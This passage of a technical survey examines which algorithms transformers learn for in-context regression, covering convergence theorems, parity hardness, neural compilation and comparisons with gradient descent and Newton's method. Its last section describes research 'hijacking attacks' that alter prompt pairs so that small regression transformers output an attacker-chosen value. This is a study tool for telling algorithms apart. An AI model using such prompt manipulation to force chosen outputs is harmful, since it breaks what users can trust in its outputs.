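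Their convergence theorem covers standard normal inputs and prompt lengths of at least $d$ times logarithmic factors. Training starts with two symmetric blocks that share eigenvectors, and all but one of the other entries are zero. One block has only negative eigenvalues and the other only positive ones. In the two-weight example, this would amount to starting with the correct sign of $pq$, so training can't stall at zero. The proof also fixes one entry at $-1$ throughout training so that the matrices can't be rescaled. Under these assumptions, gradient flow brings the training loss close to zero in a time that grows with $\log d$.

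The training data limit what this proves about in-context learning. For every step except the last, the target is the result of the corresponding gradient step, computed beforehand with a fixed step size. The network is therefore trained to continue a written-out run of gradient descent. The proof shows that gradient training can teach a network to copy an algorithm from worked examples, which is relevant to chain of thought, but not that a network arrives at gradient descent when its training data contain only inputs and outputs, as in Garg and colleagues' experiments.

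Copying is still difficult because the trained network works from its own previous estimates, so small errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that these errors stay under control. They also prove that the network can run for more steps than it was trained on, and that it works for inputs with other variances if gradient descent with step size $\eta$ converges for those variances.

### Heavy-ball steps without a heavy-ball teacher

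*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (Cai and Cao, October 2026) addresses the copying problem. Its network is similar, but the tokens also mark the step number. In stage 1, the network learns to continue written-out gradient descent, as in Huang and colleagues' set-up. In stage 2, it works from its own estimates, and the target at every step is the true $w$.

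They prove that after stage 2 the network approximates the heavy-ball method, which adds a fraction of the previous move to each gradient step:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t\nabla\ell(w_t)+\beta_t(w_t-w_{t-1}).$$

Here $\ell$ is half the average squared error on the examples. No training example contains a heavy-ball step, and Cai and Cao describe this as the discovery of a new algorithm. In their proof, every gradient step multiplies the error by a matrix that depends on $S$. So after $t$ steps, any method that combines gradient steps with earlier estimates gives an estimate that is a polynomial in $S$ of degree at most $t$, applied to the true $w$. The heavy-ball method with the best coefficients gives the polynomial with the lowest average error. The step markers let the network combine its earlier estimates, and the stage 2 loss rewards a low average error. As in the one-layer theorem, a named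 algorithm emerges because it is the best one the architecture can implement.

Heavy ball improves on gradient descent only if $S$ varies enough between directions. Cai and Cao therefore let the prompt length grow in proportion to the dimension, with at least ten examples per dimension, so that $S$ does not approach the identity. With exactly ten examples per dimension, standard formulas for large $d$ imply that the squared error eventually shrinks by a factor of about ten per heavy-ball step and about three per gradient step with the best fixed step size.

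The theorem is restrictive in other ways. The number of steps $T$ grows only as $(\log d)^{1/4}$, so raising the dimension $d$ from a thousand to a billion increases $T$ by less than a third. To guarantee a relative error of $\varepsilon$, $d$ must be of order $\exp(\log^4(1/\varepsilon))$, which is a small constant for $\varepsilon=0.5$ but more than a trillion for $\varepsilon=0.1$. The theorem also covers only the second half of the steps, and the network runs one step behind the heavy-ball method.

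The experiments suggest that much weaker conditions are enough. Cai and Cao trained networks with 12 and 16 dimensions, two examples per dimension and 24 steps, from random initialisation with Adam. The networks' errors closely matched those of heavy ball. Networks that had only stage 1, or no step markers, performed about as well as gradient descent. Training from random weights with stage 2 alone failed because the gradients became infinite or undefined, and a smaller learning rate only delayed this. The best weights for stage 2 are the same whether or not stage 1 comes first, so knowing the global minimum would not have been enough to predict which networks reached it.

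| Theorem | Network | Inputs | Start of training | Examples per prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, Theorem 3 | $L$ linear layers, one free block each | Covariance $\Sigma$ | Doesn't apply | Any number | Near-stationary points run preconditioned gradient descent |
| Gatmiry and colleagues, Theorem 3.2 | One linear layer, looped | Covariance $\Sigma$ | Doesn't apply | $\sqrt n\ge 8Ld^2\,4^L$ | Global minimum runs preconditioned gradient descent |
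| Gatmiry and colleagues, Theorem 3.3 | The same | Standard normal | $u=0$ | $\sqrt n>16L\cdot16^L$ for a useful bound | Gradient flow converges, with a high floor on the loss |
| Huang and colleagues, Theorem 4.3 | The same | As in Gatmiry and colleagues' set-up | $A$ of bounded size | At least $d$ times log factors | Gradient flow converges, and looping beats one step |
| Huang and colleagues, Theorem 4.1 | One linear layer, chain of thought | Standard normal | Two blocks with matching structure | At least $d$ times log factors | Gradient flow copies gradient descent |
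| Cai and Cao, Theorem 3.3 | The same, with step markers | Standard normal | Mostly zeros, one block fixed | Proportional to $d$, at least $10d$ | Two-stage training approximates heavy ball |

### Softmax, feed-forward layers, lasso and selection

No theorem in this section covers a softmax transformer with feed-forward layers, and none covers lasso or algorithm selection. This month, Cai and Cao still listed softmax attention, more general learning tasks and standard optimisers such as AdamW as future work. Gatmiry and colleagues named non-linear attention and separate weights for each layer as open problems in 2024.

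Some results relax one restriction at a time. For example, *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* analyses a trained softmax layer. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* proves a convergence theorem for two-valued outputs.

The proofs above depend on linear attention because the layer's output is a polynomial in the weights and the prompt. The average loss over Gaussian prompts therefore reduces to averages of powers of $S$, which can be computed or bounded. This calculation doesn't work for softmax, which divides by a sum of exponentials, or for the soft-thresholding step in lasso, which has a kink.

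For lasso and algorithm selection, the closest results about training come from Bai and colleagues, who assume that training reaches the lowest loss and then bound the prediction error. This is a substantial assumption, because for some tasks researchers have proved that suitable weights exist but that gradient training doesn't find them.

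## Tasks where a construction exists and training misses it

Parity is the best-known task of this kind. The network has to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed transformer weights that solve it. The first attention layer averages the symbols to find the fraction of ones, say 37 out of 100. A feed-forward stage then marks the token at position 37, and the second attention layer checks whether the marked position is even or odd. One marked token among 100 barely changes an average, so layer normalisation has to scale the result up.

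Training doesn't find these weights, or any others that work on long strings. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, trained transformers with two to six layers on 10,000 strings of 100 symbols. The networks failed on parity. With the same procedure, every network learned to copy the first symbol perfectly and to decide whether a string has more ones than zeros (majority).

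### Why random weights almost never compute parity

The sensitivity of a string is the number of positions where changing the symbol changes the answer. For parity, every string of 100 symbols has sensitivity 100. For majority, a string of 100 symbols with 70 ones has sensitivity zero, because no single change reverses the outcome. Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many strings of sensitivity zero once the strings are long enough. Parity has none, so the network can't compute parity at those lengths.

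The proof follows the effect of changing one symbol out of $N$:

1. Softmax divides attention among all the tokens. With weights of bounded size, each symbol gets a share of order $1/N$, so changing one symbol moves the final token by a similarly small amount.
2. Only layer normalisation can magnify this change without limit. It divides each token by $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the token's entries and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
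3. If $\epsilon$ is positive, the magnification has an upper limit that doesn't depend on $N$. For long enough strings the change is then too small to reverse any answer, and the network gives the same answer to every string.
4. If $\epsilon=0$, there is no limit, but a large magnification requires a token whose $D$ entries are almost equal. Random weights make the spread smaller than $r$ with a probability of order $r^{D-1}$, which is tiny when $D$ is large.

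Adding up these probabilities over many strings and all lengths gives the theorem for $\epsilon=0$. With probability 1, a random transformer with $L$ layers has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero for all sufficiently large $N$. The theorem requires the network to answer by a fixed margin, so a correct but ever less confident answer counts as a failure.

Insensitive functions are more common, but that only partly explains this. If a coin toss decided the answer for each string, the chance that at least one string has sensitivity zero would be about 63%, not 100%.

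However, "sufficiently large" can mean very long strings. With two layers and 128 entries per token, the bound gives $N^{26.75}$ insensitive strings, which is more than exist at length 100, and it cannot take effect below 206 symbols. The result for positive $\epsilon$ can need far longer strings. With the common setting $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, two layers could magnify a change by a factor of about ten billion, so the proof gives no guarantee until $N$ is at least comparable to that.

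The theorem also rules out copying the first symbol, since every string has sensitivity 1 on that task, but the trained networks learned it perfectly at length 100. So the theorem can't fully explain the failure on parity at the same length. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only for long inputs.

The theorem is about random weights, and the paper uses Bayesian arguments and experiments to argue that the result also applies to trained weights. It calls parity "provably unlearnable" because the weights that compute it at all lengths occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. But the weights that take an exact gradient step in regression also occupy zero volume, and gradient flow provably reaches them in the one-layer case. Zero volume means that random guessing won't find the weights, but it doesn't determine whether training will.

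### A loss that gives no direction

The obstacle is clearer in a variant of parity where the answer depends on a hidden subset $S$ of $k$ of the $n$ input bits, which the network has to find. With the bits written as $\pm1$, the parity $p_S$ is the product of the bits in $S$.

For squared error, the gradient with respect to one weight depends on $S$ only through the average of $p_S\,g$, where $g$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. Parities of different subsets are uncorrelated on random inputs, so

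$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}[p_S\,g]^2\le \mathbb{E}[g^2].$$

The fixed amount on the right limits the total across all possible subsets. With 20 hidden bits out of 40, there are about 138 billion subsets, and the part of the gradient that depends on $S$ is typically at most 1/371,000 of the size of $g$, so small errors in the gradient hide it completely.

Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved this for the case where $k$ grows in proportion to $n$. If the gradients contain suitably chosen small errors and training takes only polynomially many steps, the model's average squared error stays close to 1, the error of always answering zero. This holds for any differentiable model, even if some setting of its weights would solve the task.

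The cycle task has a similar obstacle. The input lists the edges of a graph that is either one cycle of $2n$ points or two cycles of $n$ points, and the network has to determine whether two given points are connected. A transformer of sufficient depth can compute this. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (*How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, 2024) trained networks modelled on GPT-2 on 512 new graphs per step. The 10-million-parameter network failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps for $n \geq 7$, and larger networks also needed rapidly more steps as $n$ grew.

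Any $n-1$ edges look the same whether there is one cycle or two, so a network that combines only that many does no better than guessing. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance only if a fixed number of tokens, together with the overall count of each symbol, carries some information about the answer. They prove this for one version of the cycle task. This condition doesn't explain the failure on whole-string parity, where the count of ones determines the answer.

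### Majority is learnable after all

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*, claim a similar result for majority. Their conditions are close to those of Kim and Suzuki:

- The answer is the majority of a hidden set of $k$ of the $d$ input bits, with $k$ proportional to $d$.
- The training method sees gradients with small errors and asks for only polynomially many of them.
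- The model's own gradients have bounded size.

The theorems state that the average squared error stays close to 1 for transformers and every other differentiable model, even when the number of training examples is polynomial or exponential in $d$.

A counterexample refutes this. Suppose the hidden set contains half the bits, and a model with a single weight $\theta$ outputs $\theta$ times the majority of all the bits. Fix $\theta$ at $1/2$, with no training. For long strings, the majority of all the bits agrees with the majority of the hidden half about 75% of the time. The squared error is 1/4 when they agree and 9/4 when they don't, for an average of 0.75.

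The mistake comes from adapting the parity proof, which relies on the product of two different parities being equally likely to be 1 or −1. Majorities of overlapping sets tend to agree. For example, the product of the majorities over $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{1,2,4\}$ averages 1/2, so the bound on the gradient fails.

Gradients easily reveal which bits a hidden majority depends on. With 50 hidden bits out of 100, each hidden bit has a correlation of about 0.11 with the answer, and the other bits have none. In a sample of 10,000 examples, the random error in each measured correlation is about 0.01, so even a linear model can identify the hidden bits. The experiments of Kövér and colleagues also support this, since networks trained on hidden majorities had sensitivities that resembled those of networks that had learned majority of the whole string. Majority, unlike parity, is therefore not an example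 of a construction that training misses.

### Algorithms compiled into weights

For a known algorithm, researchers can also write suitable weights directly and compare them with trained ones. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, do this for graph attention networks, a relative of the transformer in which each point of a graph receives information only from its neighbours. They call the technique neural compilation and study three algorithms:

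- Breadth-first search explores a graph level by level and can process all the points of a level at once.
- Bellman–Ford finds shortest paths by repeatedly updating the distances at all points in parallel.
- Depth-first search follows one path to its end before it backtracks, so each step has to wait for the previous one.

They compiled the first two into networks with about 500 parameters and four entries per point. They trained networks on depth-first search but did not compile it. Most of the training data included traces, records of the algorithm's intermediate states. The table gives the average accuracy over many training runs, with the best run in brackets.

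| Training | Breadth-first | Bellman–Ford | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with traces | 94.8% (99.7%) | 86.6% (92.2%) | 11.8% (21.0%) |
| Without traces | 98.7% (100%) | 90.1% (91.8%) | 16.5% (20.6%) |
| Traces made more alike | 92.9% (95.6%) | Not tested | 11.7% (20.8%) |
| 500 parameters | 81.6% (99.6%) | 39.0% (59.1%) | Not tested |

The third row addresses the objection that depth-first search might be harder only because its traces are longer and more complicated. Saldyt and Kambhampati made the breadth-first traces artificially sequential and reduced the depth-first traces to the same kind of information, but the difference remained. They propose, as a preliminary hypothesis, that gradient training is best at learning shallow parallel algorithms.

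The low depth-first scores are for graphs larger than those in training. On graphs of the trained sizes, accuracy was about 99%, so the networks learned the training task but didn't generalize to larger graphs. There is also no compiled network for depth-first search, so the study doesn't establish that suitable weights exist in this architecture. Parity is also a problem for the hypothesis, because it is hard to learn even though it has a shallow parallel algorithm, which multiplies the bits in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on.

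The 500-parameter networks are the cleanest test of whether training finds a construction, because suitable weights of exactly that size exist. Among 1,024 random starting points, the best breadth-first network came close to perfect accuracy, but the best Bellman–Ford network reached only 59%. Architecture changes that made compilation easier raised the Bellman–Ford figure to 89%.

Saldyt and Kambhampati also continued training from compiled weights. Accuracy fell to an average of 81% for one algorithm and 82% for the other, and depended strongly on the order of the training data. So training often moved away from a correct solution even when it started there.

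They then tested whether accurate networks used the intended algorithm by comparing the networks' attention patterns with those of the compiled network and checking how well the networks predicted the traces. Both the attention patterns and the predictions agreed with the algorithm in the first few steps and then diverged, even for breadth-first search. A network's accuracy was not strongly related to how closely it followed the algorithm.

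### Changing the training recipe

The hardness results for hidden parity apply to training on inputs and final answers alone. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that training in stages avoids this difficulty. They arrange the hidden bits in a tree where each node is the product of the two below it. With eight hidden bits, the tree has four products of pairs, then two products of those, and finally the answer.

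Training takes one stage for each level of the tree:

1. In the first stage, the sequence contains all the intermediate products, and the first layer learns to compute each one from the two below it.
2. In the second stage, zeros replace the four products of pairs. The first layer now supplies them, and the second layer learns to combine them.
3. In the third stage, zeros also replace the next two products, and the third layer learns to compute the answer.

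For $k$ hidden bits, this takes $\log_2 k$ stages with one gradient step each and a number of examples polynomial in $n$. The trained network computes its answer in a single pass, without writing out any products.

The supervision breaks an impossible search into many easy ones, because a network learning the product of two bits gets a usable signal from each pair. Each layer computes the product by averaging the two bits and applying a function that maps 0 to −1 and both 1 and −1 to 1. For example, 1 and −1 average to 0, so the layer outputs −1.

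The proof supplies much of the solution in advance. The function that turns averages into products is fixed, attention depends only on positions, and the training procedure rounds the weights to whole numbers after each step. The intermediate products also reveal the hidden bits indirectly, and only someone who knows the subset could provide these products. The theorem is therefore consistent with the hardness results, and it shows that they depend on the training data as well as on the network.

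Intermediate steps also help when the network writes them out. Earlier proofs show that even a one-layer transformer can learn hidden parity efficiently if its training data include the steps. For parity of the whole string, Abbe and colleagues used steps that each depend only on the one before, and networks trained on strings of up to 30 bits also worked on strings of 50 to 55 bits. They also argue that extra space for intermediate results isn't enough unless the network is trained on what to write there.

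### Regression gives partial credit

In-context regression lacks the main obstacle to learning parity, where a network that uses 99 of 100 bits does no better than guessing. In regression, even a small part of the right gradient step reduces the error, so training can improve the network gradually. With ten examples in ten dimensions, a linear attention layer with a step size of 0.1 has 18% less error than always answering zero. One example among many also has little influence on the least-squares prediction, which suits a layer that averages over its inputs.

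Garg and colleagues' network learned linear regression in context, so parity is no reason to expect transformers to fail at this. Parity is more relevant to the constructions for algorithm selection, where a network gains nothing over a single good fit until it can compare several candidates. A network could instead improve gradually, for example by adjusting one ridge penalty to the noise, and never learn the construction.

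The dependence on the training recipe does carry over. Cai and Cao's networks, for example, needed the first stage of training in order to reach the heavy-ball method in the second stage. A claim about which algorithm transformers learn therefore has to specify the training procedure as well as the architecture and loss function.

The graph experiments are the closest parallel to regression, where it is unclear which algorithm a successful network has learned. The breadth-first networks were almost perfectly accurate but did not follow the compiled algorithm beyond the first few steps.

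## Comparing predictions with those of known algorithms

The simplest check on a trained network is to give it new prompts and compare its predictions with those of textbook methods. This comparison can only distinguish methods whose predictions differ on those prompts. On the three-pair prompt, one gradient step from zero and lasso with a penalty of 1 both give the weights $(1,0)$, so they agree on every query and a network that matches one also matches the other.

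Doubling the three outputs makes the gradient step give the weights $(2,0)$ and lasso give $(3,-1)$, because the penalty is now smaller relative to the outputs. For the query $(1,2)$, the gradient step predicts 2 and lasso predicts 1. For the query $(1,1)$, both methods still predict 2, so distinguishing them requires suitable queries as well as suitable examples.

### How different the candidates need to be

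Let $D(f,g)$ be the root mean square difference between the predictions of $f$ and $g$ over a set of prompts. This is a distance, so for a network $h$ and two candidate algorithms $A$ and $B$,

$$D(h,B)\;\ge\; D(A,B)-D(h,A).$$

If the network is 0.1 away from $A$, and $A$ and $B$ are 1 apart, the network is at least 0.9 away from $B$. But if $A$ and $B$ are only 0.15 apart, the network may be just as close to $B$. The network is guaranteed to be closer to $A$ than to $B$ only if $D(A,B)$ is more than twice the network's distance to $A$. Anyone who reports that a network matches an algorithm should therefore also report how far apart the candidate algorithms are on the same prompts.

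Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, build this into their measure. For candidates $G$ and $M$ they compute

$$r=\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}$$

and rescale it so that 0 means a perfect match with $G$ and 1 a perfect match with $M$. A value of 1/2 can mean that the network lies midway between the two or that it is far from both, so they report the absolute distances too. Small differences can also mislead. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), which compares networks with reference predictors on sequence data, notes that a network can beat a reference on some tasks merely because its predictions are biased.

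Prompts like those used in training have a further limitation. Let $f^*$ be the predictor with the lowest possible average squared error on the training distribution. The error of any network then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,(h-y)^2=\mathbb{E}\,(f^*-y)^2+\mathbb{E}\,(h-f^*)^2 .$$

The last term is the squared distance between the network and $f^*$, so a close match with $f^*$ means only that the network's error is close to the minimum. For the noiseless task of Garg and colleagues, $f^*$ is least squares, and for the noisy version it is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. A comparison is more informative when the network falls short of $f^*$ or when the prompts differ from the training prompts.

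### Two measures in eight dimensions

Akyürek and colleagues used two measures. The squared prediction difference (SPD) averages over example sets $E$ and new queries $x'$:

$$\mathrm{SPD}(A,B)=\mathbb{E}\,\big(f_A(E,x')-f_B(E,x')\big)^2 .$$

The other measure, the implicit linear weight difference (ILWD), compares weight vectors. A transformer doesn't output a weight vector, so they estimated one by keeping the examples fixed, running the network on many queries and fitting a linear function to its predictions. The ILWD is the average squared distance between this vector and the weights of the textbook method.

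For two linear methods and standard normal queries, SPD and ILWD are equal because the average of $(v\cdot x')^2$ is $\|v\|^2$. On the original three-pair prompt, the gradient step differs by 0 from lasso, 0.16 from ridge with a penalty of 1, and 2 from least squares. For a network, SPD also includes any part of the prediction that isn't linear in the query. A network with a small ILWD and a large SPD therefore resembles the textbook method only on average.

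The main tests used noiseless prompts of 40 pairs in eight dimensions. Akyürek and colleagues tried networks of one to 16 layers, and the one with the lowest validation loss had 16 layers, four heads and a hidden size of 512. They compared its predictions with those of least squares, ridge regression, averages over the three nearest examples, one gradient step on all the examples, and one pass of online gradient descent.

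The network agreed best with least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The nearest-neighbour averages agreed particularly badly. With fewer than eight examples, the network's predictions followed the shortest of the weight vectors that fit. For example, both $(2,0)$ and $(2,5)$ fit the single pair $(1,0)\to2$, but for the query $(1,2)$ the shorter vector predicts 2 and the longer one predicts 12. Following the shortest vector adds nothing to the agreement with $f^*$, because the hidden vectors come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the shortest fit is the average of all the vectors that remain possible and therefore gives $f^*$.

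For noisy data, Akyürek and colleagues varied $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ and compared the networks with ridge regression at several penalties. In every case the closest match was ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, which is again $f^*$.

Long runs of gradient descent from zero also converge to the least-squares fit with the smallest norm. The gradient methods in the comparison took only one step or one pass over the data, so the transformer's poor agreement with them rules out only very short runs.

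The results on depth are more informative, because shallow networks fall well short of $f^*$. On noiseless prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, Akyürek and colleagues found these best matches:

| Layers | Closest textbook method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, but a poor match in absolute terms |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

They describe the changes as algorithmic phase transitions. But which algorithm is closest depends on which ones are compared. In the one-dimensional example with the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, gradient descent gave 0.8 and then 1.2, while ridge regression gives $8/(5+\lambda)$. Penalties of 5 and 5/3 therefore reproduce the first two gradient steps exactly. In several dimensions the two methods shrink the weights similarly but not identically. A network that took two to four gradient steps might therefore look most like ridge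 regression if the comparison didn't include gradient descent with that few steps.

Akyürek and colleagues place these tests at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves rather than the steps it takes. They used probes to study the steps.

### The variety of training tasks

The best match also depends on how many different hidden vectors the training prompts contain. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained networks on a fixed pool of vectors in eight dimensions, with up to 16 noisy examples per prompt. For such a pool, $f^*$ is an average of the pool's vectors, weighted by how well each fits the examples. Networks trained on up to about 64 vectors matched this average and did badly on new vectors. With larger pools they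 moved towards ridge regression. Above a threshold of between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ vectors, more training prompts brought them even closer to ridge, although the pool average had a lower training loss, so low loss does not explain the match here. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same two kinds of behaviour in regression, classification and a task of estimating the mix of balls in an urn. For pools of intermediate size, their networks first behaved like the general method and, after more training, like the pool average. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) also reports that a larger pool narrows the gap between seen and unseen tasks. The range of vectors in training matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), the training vectors came from a cap on a sphere, and the networks handled vectors from the opposite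 side only when the cap extended to about 120 degrees from its centre.

### Matching layers to steps

Methods that converge to the least-squares solution take different numbers of steps to reach it. Deqing Fu and colleagues used this difference in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They trained a GPT-2 network with 12 layers and eight heads on Garg and colleagues' 20-dimensional task, with up to 40 examples. They then froze the network and, for each layer, retrained only the final linear map to predict the outputs from that layer's activations. The predictions improved from layer to layer.

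Their main candidate was the iterative Newton method, which approximates the inverse of $X^\top X$ without dividing by a matrix:

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kX^\top X M_k,\qquad \hat w_k=M_kX^\top y .$$

Multiplying out shows why it is fast:

$$I-M_{k+1}X^\top X=(I-M_kX^\top X)^2 .$$

Each iteration of Newton's method squares the relative error, whereas each step of gradient descent multiplies it by a fixed factor. In the one-dimensional example, $X^\top X=5$ and $X^\top y=8$. Starting from $M_0=0.1$, Newton's estimates are 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.594. Gradient descent reaches these values after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps.

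Fu and colleagues compared a layer with a step by taking the cosine between their lists of errors at all positions of a prompt, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. They also took the cosine between weight vectors, which they fitted to the predictions much as Akyürek and colleagues had. They then looked for the number of steps most similar to each layer.

From layer 3 to layer 9, the best-matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer. The best-matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The last few layers essentially computed least squares. A 24-layer network converged in the same way.

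A further experiment used inputs on which the candidate algorithms differ more. Half of the input directions had variance 100 and the other half variance 1, and the directions changed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for them. Gradient descent now needed 2,000 steps to converge. The network closely matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on ordinary inputs.

Fu and colleagues concluded that transformers learn an approximate second-order method, without claiming that it is Newton's. BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients, showed the same linear relation with the layers. Conjugate gradient and limited-memory BFGS converged more slowly than the network. The results are strong evidence against the network taking one plain gradient step per layer, as von Oswald and colleagues' basic construction does.

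They also proved that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers. Running 21 iterations this way takes 29 layers, but the trained network had only 12. So the network can't have been using this construction as written, even though the paper presents the proof as support for its empirical findings.

### Why a curve over layers is still about outputs

Retraining the final map at every layer still only compares predictions. If the map at layer 5 predicts well, the activations there contain enough information to predict $y$ with a linear map, but they need not contain $M_k$, and layer 6 need not start from the map's estimate. As with the logit lens, predictions could also improve from layer to layer in a network that gathers information and computes its answer only at the end.

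A curve reveals little about the operations that produced it, as the Newton method illustrates. If $M_0$ is a small multiple of the identity matrix, $k$ Newton iterations give exactly the same weights as $2^k$ gradient steps, in any number of dimensions. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of $X^\top X$, so the correspondence is not exact in their experiments, but a predictor that matches a late Newton iterate would usually also match some much later gradient step. They report that gradient descent had comparable similarity with the later layers. The evidence against gradient descent therefore comes from the number of steps and an assumption about how many steps a layer can perform. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, according to later work, a variant of gradient descent can imitate the Newton method and reach second-order convergence speed.

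Searching for the best-matching step makes a match easier to find, since any sequence of improving predictions will resemble some step of any convergent method. The important evidence is the pattern across layers, which the search could not have forced into a straight line. Cosine similarity also ignores size, so two sets of errors can score 1 even if one is ten times as large as the other. Fu and colleagues state that ordinary distances gave the same overall result.

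They compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on a better-targeted input: an example that had already appeared in the prompt. Least squares on noiseless data reproduces every example, but online gradient descent tends to lose its fit to early ones. Suppose the weights start at zero, the pairs arrive in the order $(1,0)\to2$, $(1,1)\to1$, $(0,1)\to-1$, and each online step is just long enough to fit the newest pair. The final weights are $(1.5,-1)$, which predict $-1$ correctly for the last input but 1.5 instead of 2 for the first. The LSTM showed this bias towards recent examples, and the transformer reproduced earlier ones better.

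Network size is another kind of evidence. With one head per layer, 12-layer networks with 32 entries per token could match least squares in 20 dimensions, but smaller ones could not. A token with 32 entries is too small to hold an explicit inverse, as were the tokens in Akyürek and colleagues' smallest networks.

### Precision and scale

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, repeated the comparison with transformers of up to 64 layers, trained on problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. At first, each added layer improved accuracy more than a step of gradient descent did, as in Fu and colleagues' results. The gains then shrank, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers, and the mean squared error stopped falling at around $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent kept improving almost to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic,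 reaching an error nearly a million times smaller than the transformers'.

They also tested a 12-layer network on hidden vectors drawn at a larger scale than in training, with the same kind of inputs. Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent and the Newton method are all linear in the outputs, so multiplying every output by 10 multiplies their predictions by 10 and their squared error by 100. The network's error grew by a factor of $10^8$, so it differed from all four methods outside the range of its training data.

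Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers don't perform standard numerical algorithms. If that means exact algorithms that work at any scale, they are right. But a network could run an approximate version that breaks down on large numbers. Akyürek and colleagues' construction would too, because it multiplies numbers using GeLU's curvature near zero. Liu and colleagues' other experiments make this explanation plausible. Eight-layer transformers trained only to multiply pairs of entries reached an error of $10^{-6}$, and a single softmax attention layer provably cannot square its inputs exactly.

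Hagiwara tested his small networks only on queries from the training distribution, and he lists queries from outside it as future work.

### Prompts altered to force a chosen answer

A researcher can also search for prompts on which two methods give different predictions. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) does this with hijacking attacks, which alter part of a prompt so that the network outputs a value chosen by the attacker. If an attack that works on one network fails on another, the two compute different functions on that prompt. An attack that works on both doesn't show that they compute the same function, because they may still differ on other prompts.

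In the three-pair example, suppose an attacker wants the prediction 10 for the query $(1,2)$ and may change only the first output, $y_1$. One gradient step with $\eta=1$ predicts

$$\tfrac13\big(1\cdot y_1+2\cdot(-1)+3\cdot1\big)=\tfrac13(y_1+1),$$

so $y_1=29$ is enough. On the altered prompt, least squares gives the weights $(20,-10)$ and still predicts 0, as it did before the change. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 predicts 3.75. The attack works on gradient descent and doesn't transfer to the other two.

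For a single layer of linear attention, Anwar and colleagues prove that changing one pair is enough, with probability one, to produce any prediction the attacker chooses. The prediction is linear in each pair's output, so the attacker only has to solve one linear equation. Changing a pair's input works equally well. The result holds throughout training under the gradient flow that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett analysed.

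GPT-2-style transformers have no such formula, so Anwar and colleagues searched with gradient descent on the prompt itself. They picked some pairs at random, set the entries under attack to zero and adjusted them for 100 steps to bring the prediction close to the target. The target was

$$y_{\text{bad}}=(1-\alpha)\,w\cdot x_\star+\alpha\,w_\perp\cdot x_\star ,$$

where $w_\perp$ is a random vector perpendicular to the true $w$. With $\alpha=1$ the target has nothing to do with the correct answer. The networks had two to 16 layers, and the task was noiseless regression in 20 dimensions with 40 examples. The results average over 1,000 prompts, in most cases with three random seeds per depth. The seed determines the starting weights.

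On eight-layer networks, altering the input of a single pair was enough to bring the prediction very close to the target. Attacks on the outputs generally had to alter several pairs.

| Attack built on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style network, 3 or 6 layers | Same depth, different seed | Prediction near the target |
| Larger GPT-2-style network | Same depth, different seed | Further from the target as depth grows |
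| One gradient step, by formula | Trained linear attention layer | Prediction almost exactly at the target |
| One gradient step, by formula | GPT-2-style networks of various depths | Wrong prediction, but not the target |
| Least squares | GPT-2-style networks | Near least squares at some depths, with gaps that grow with $\alpha$ |
| GPT-2-style networks | Least squares | Larger gaps, mainly when the attack alters inputs |

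The transfer between seeds is the most surprising result, because these networks had the same architecture and training procedure, and similar errors on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues altered three inputs per prompt in this test, and altering seven outputs gave the same pattern. Attacks also transferred between small networks of different depths, but poorly from large networks to any others. Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger transformers may learn different algorithms from different seeds. The good transfer between small networks makes the test more credible, because it shows that the search doesn't only exploit the quirks of one network.

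The failure of the gradient-step attacks rules out only a single step of gradient descent as the algorithm of the GPT-2-style networks. Akyürek and colleagues had already found that a single step was the closest match only for one-layer networks, and von Oswald and colleagues proposed one step per layer. Anwar and colleagues did not build attacks on several gradient steps or on the Newton method, so their experiments do not test those candidates.

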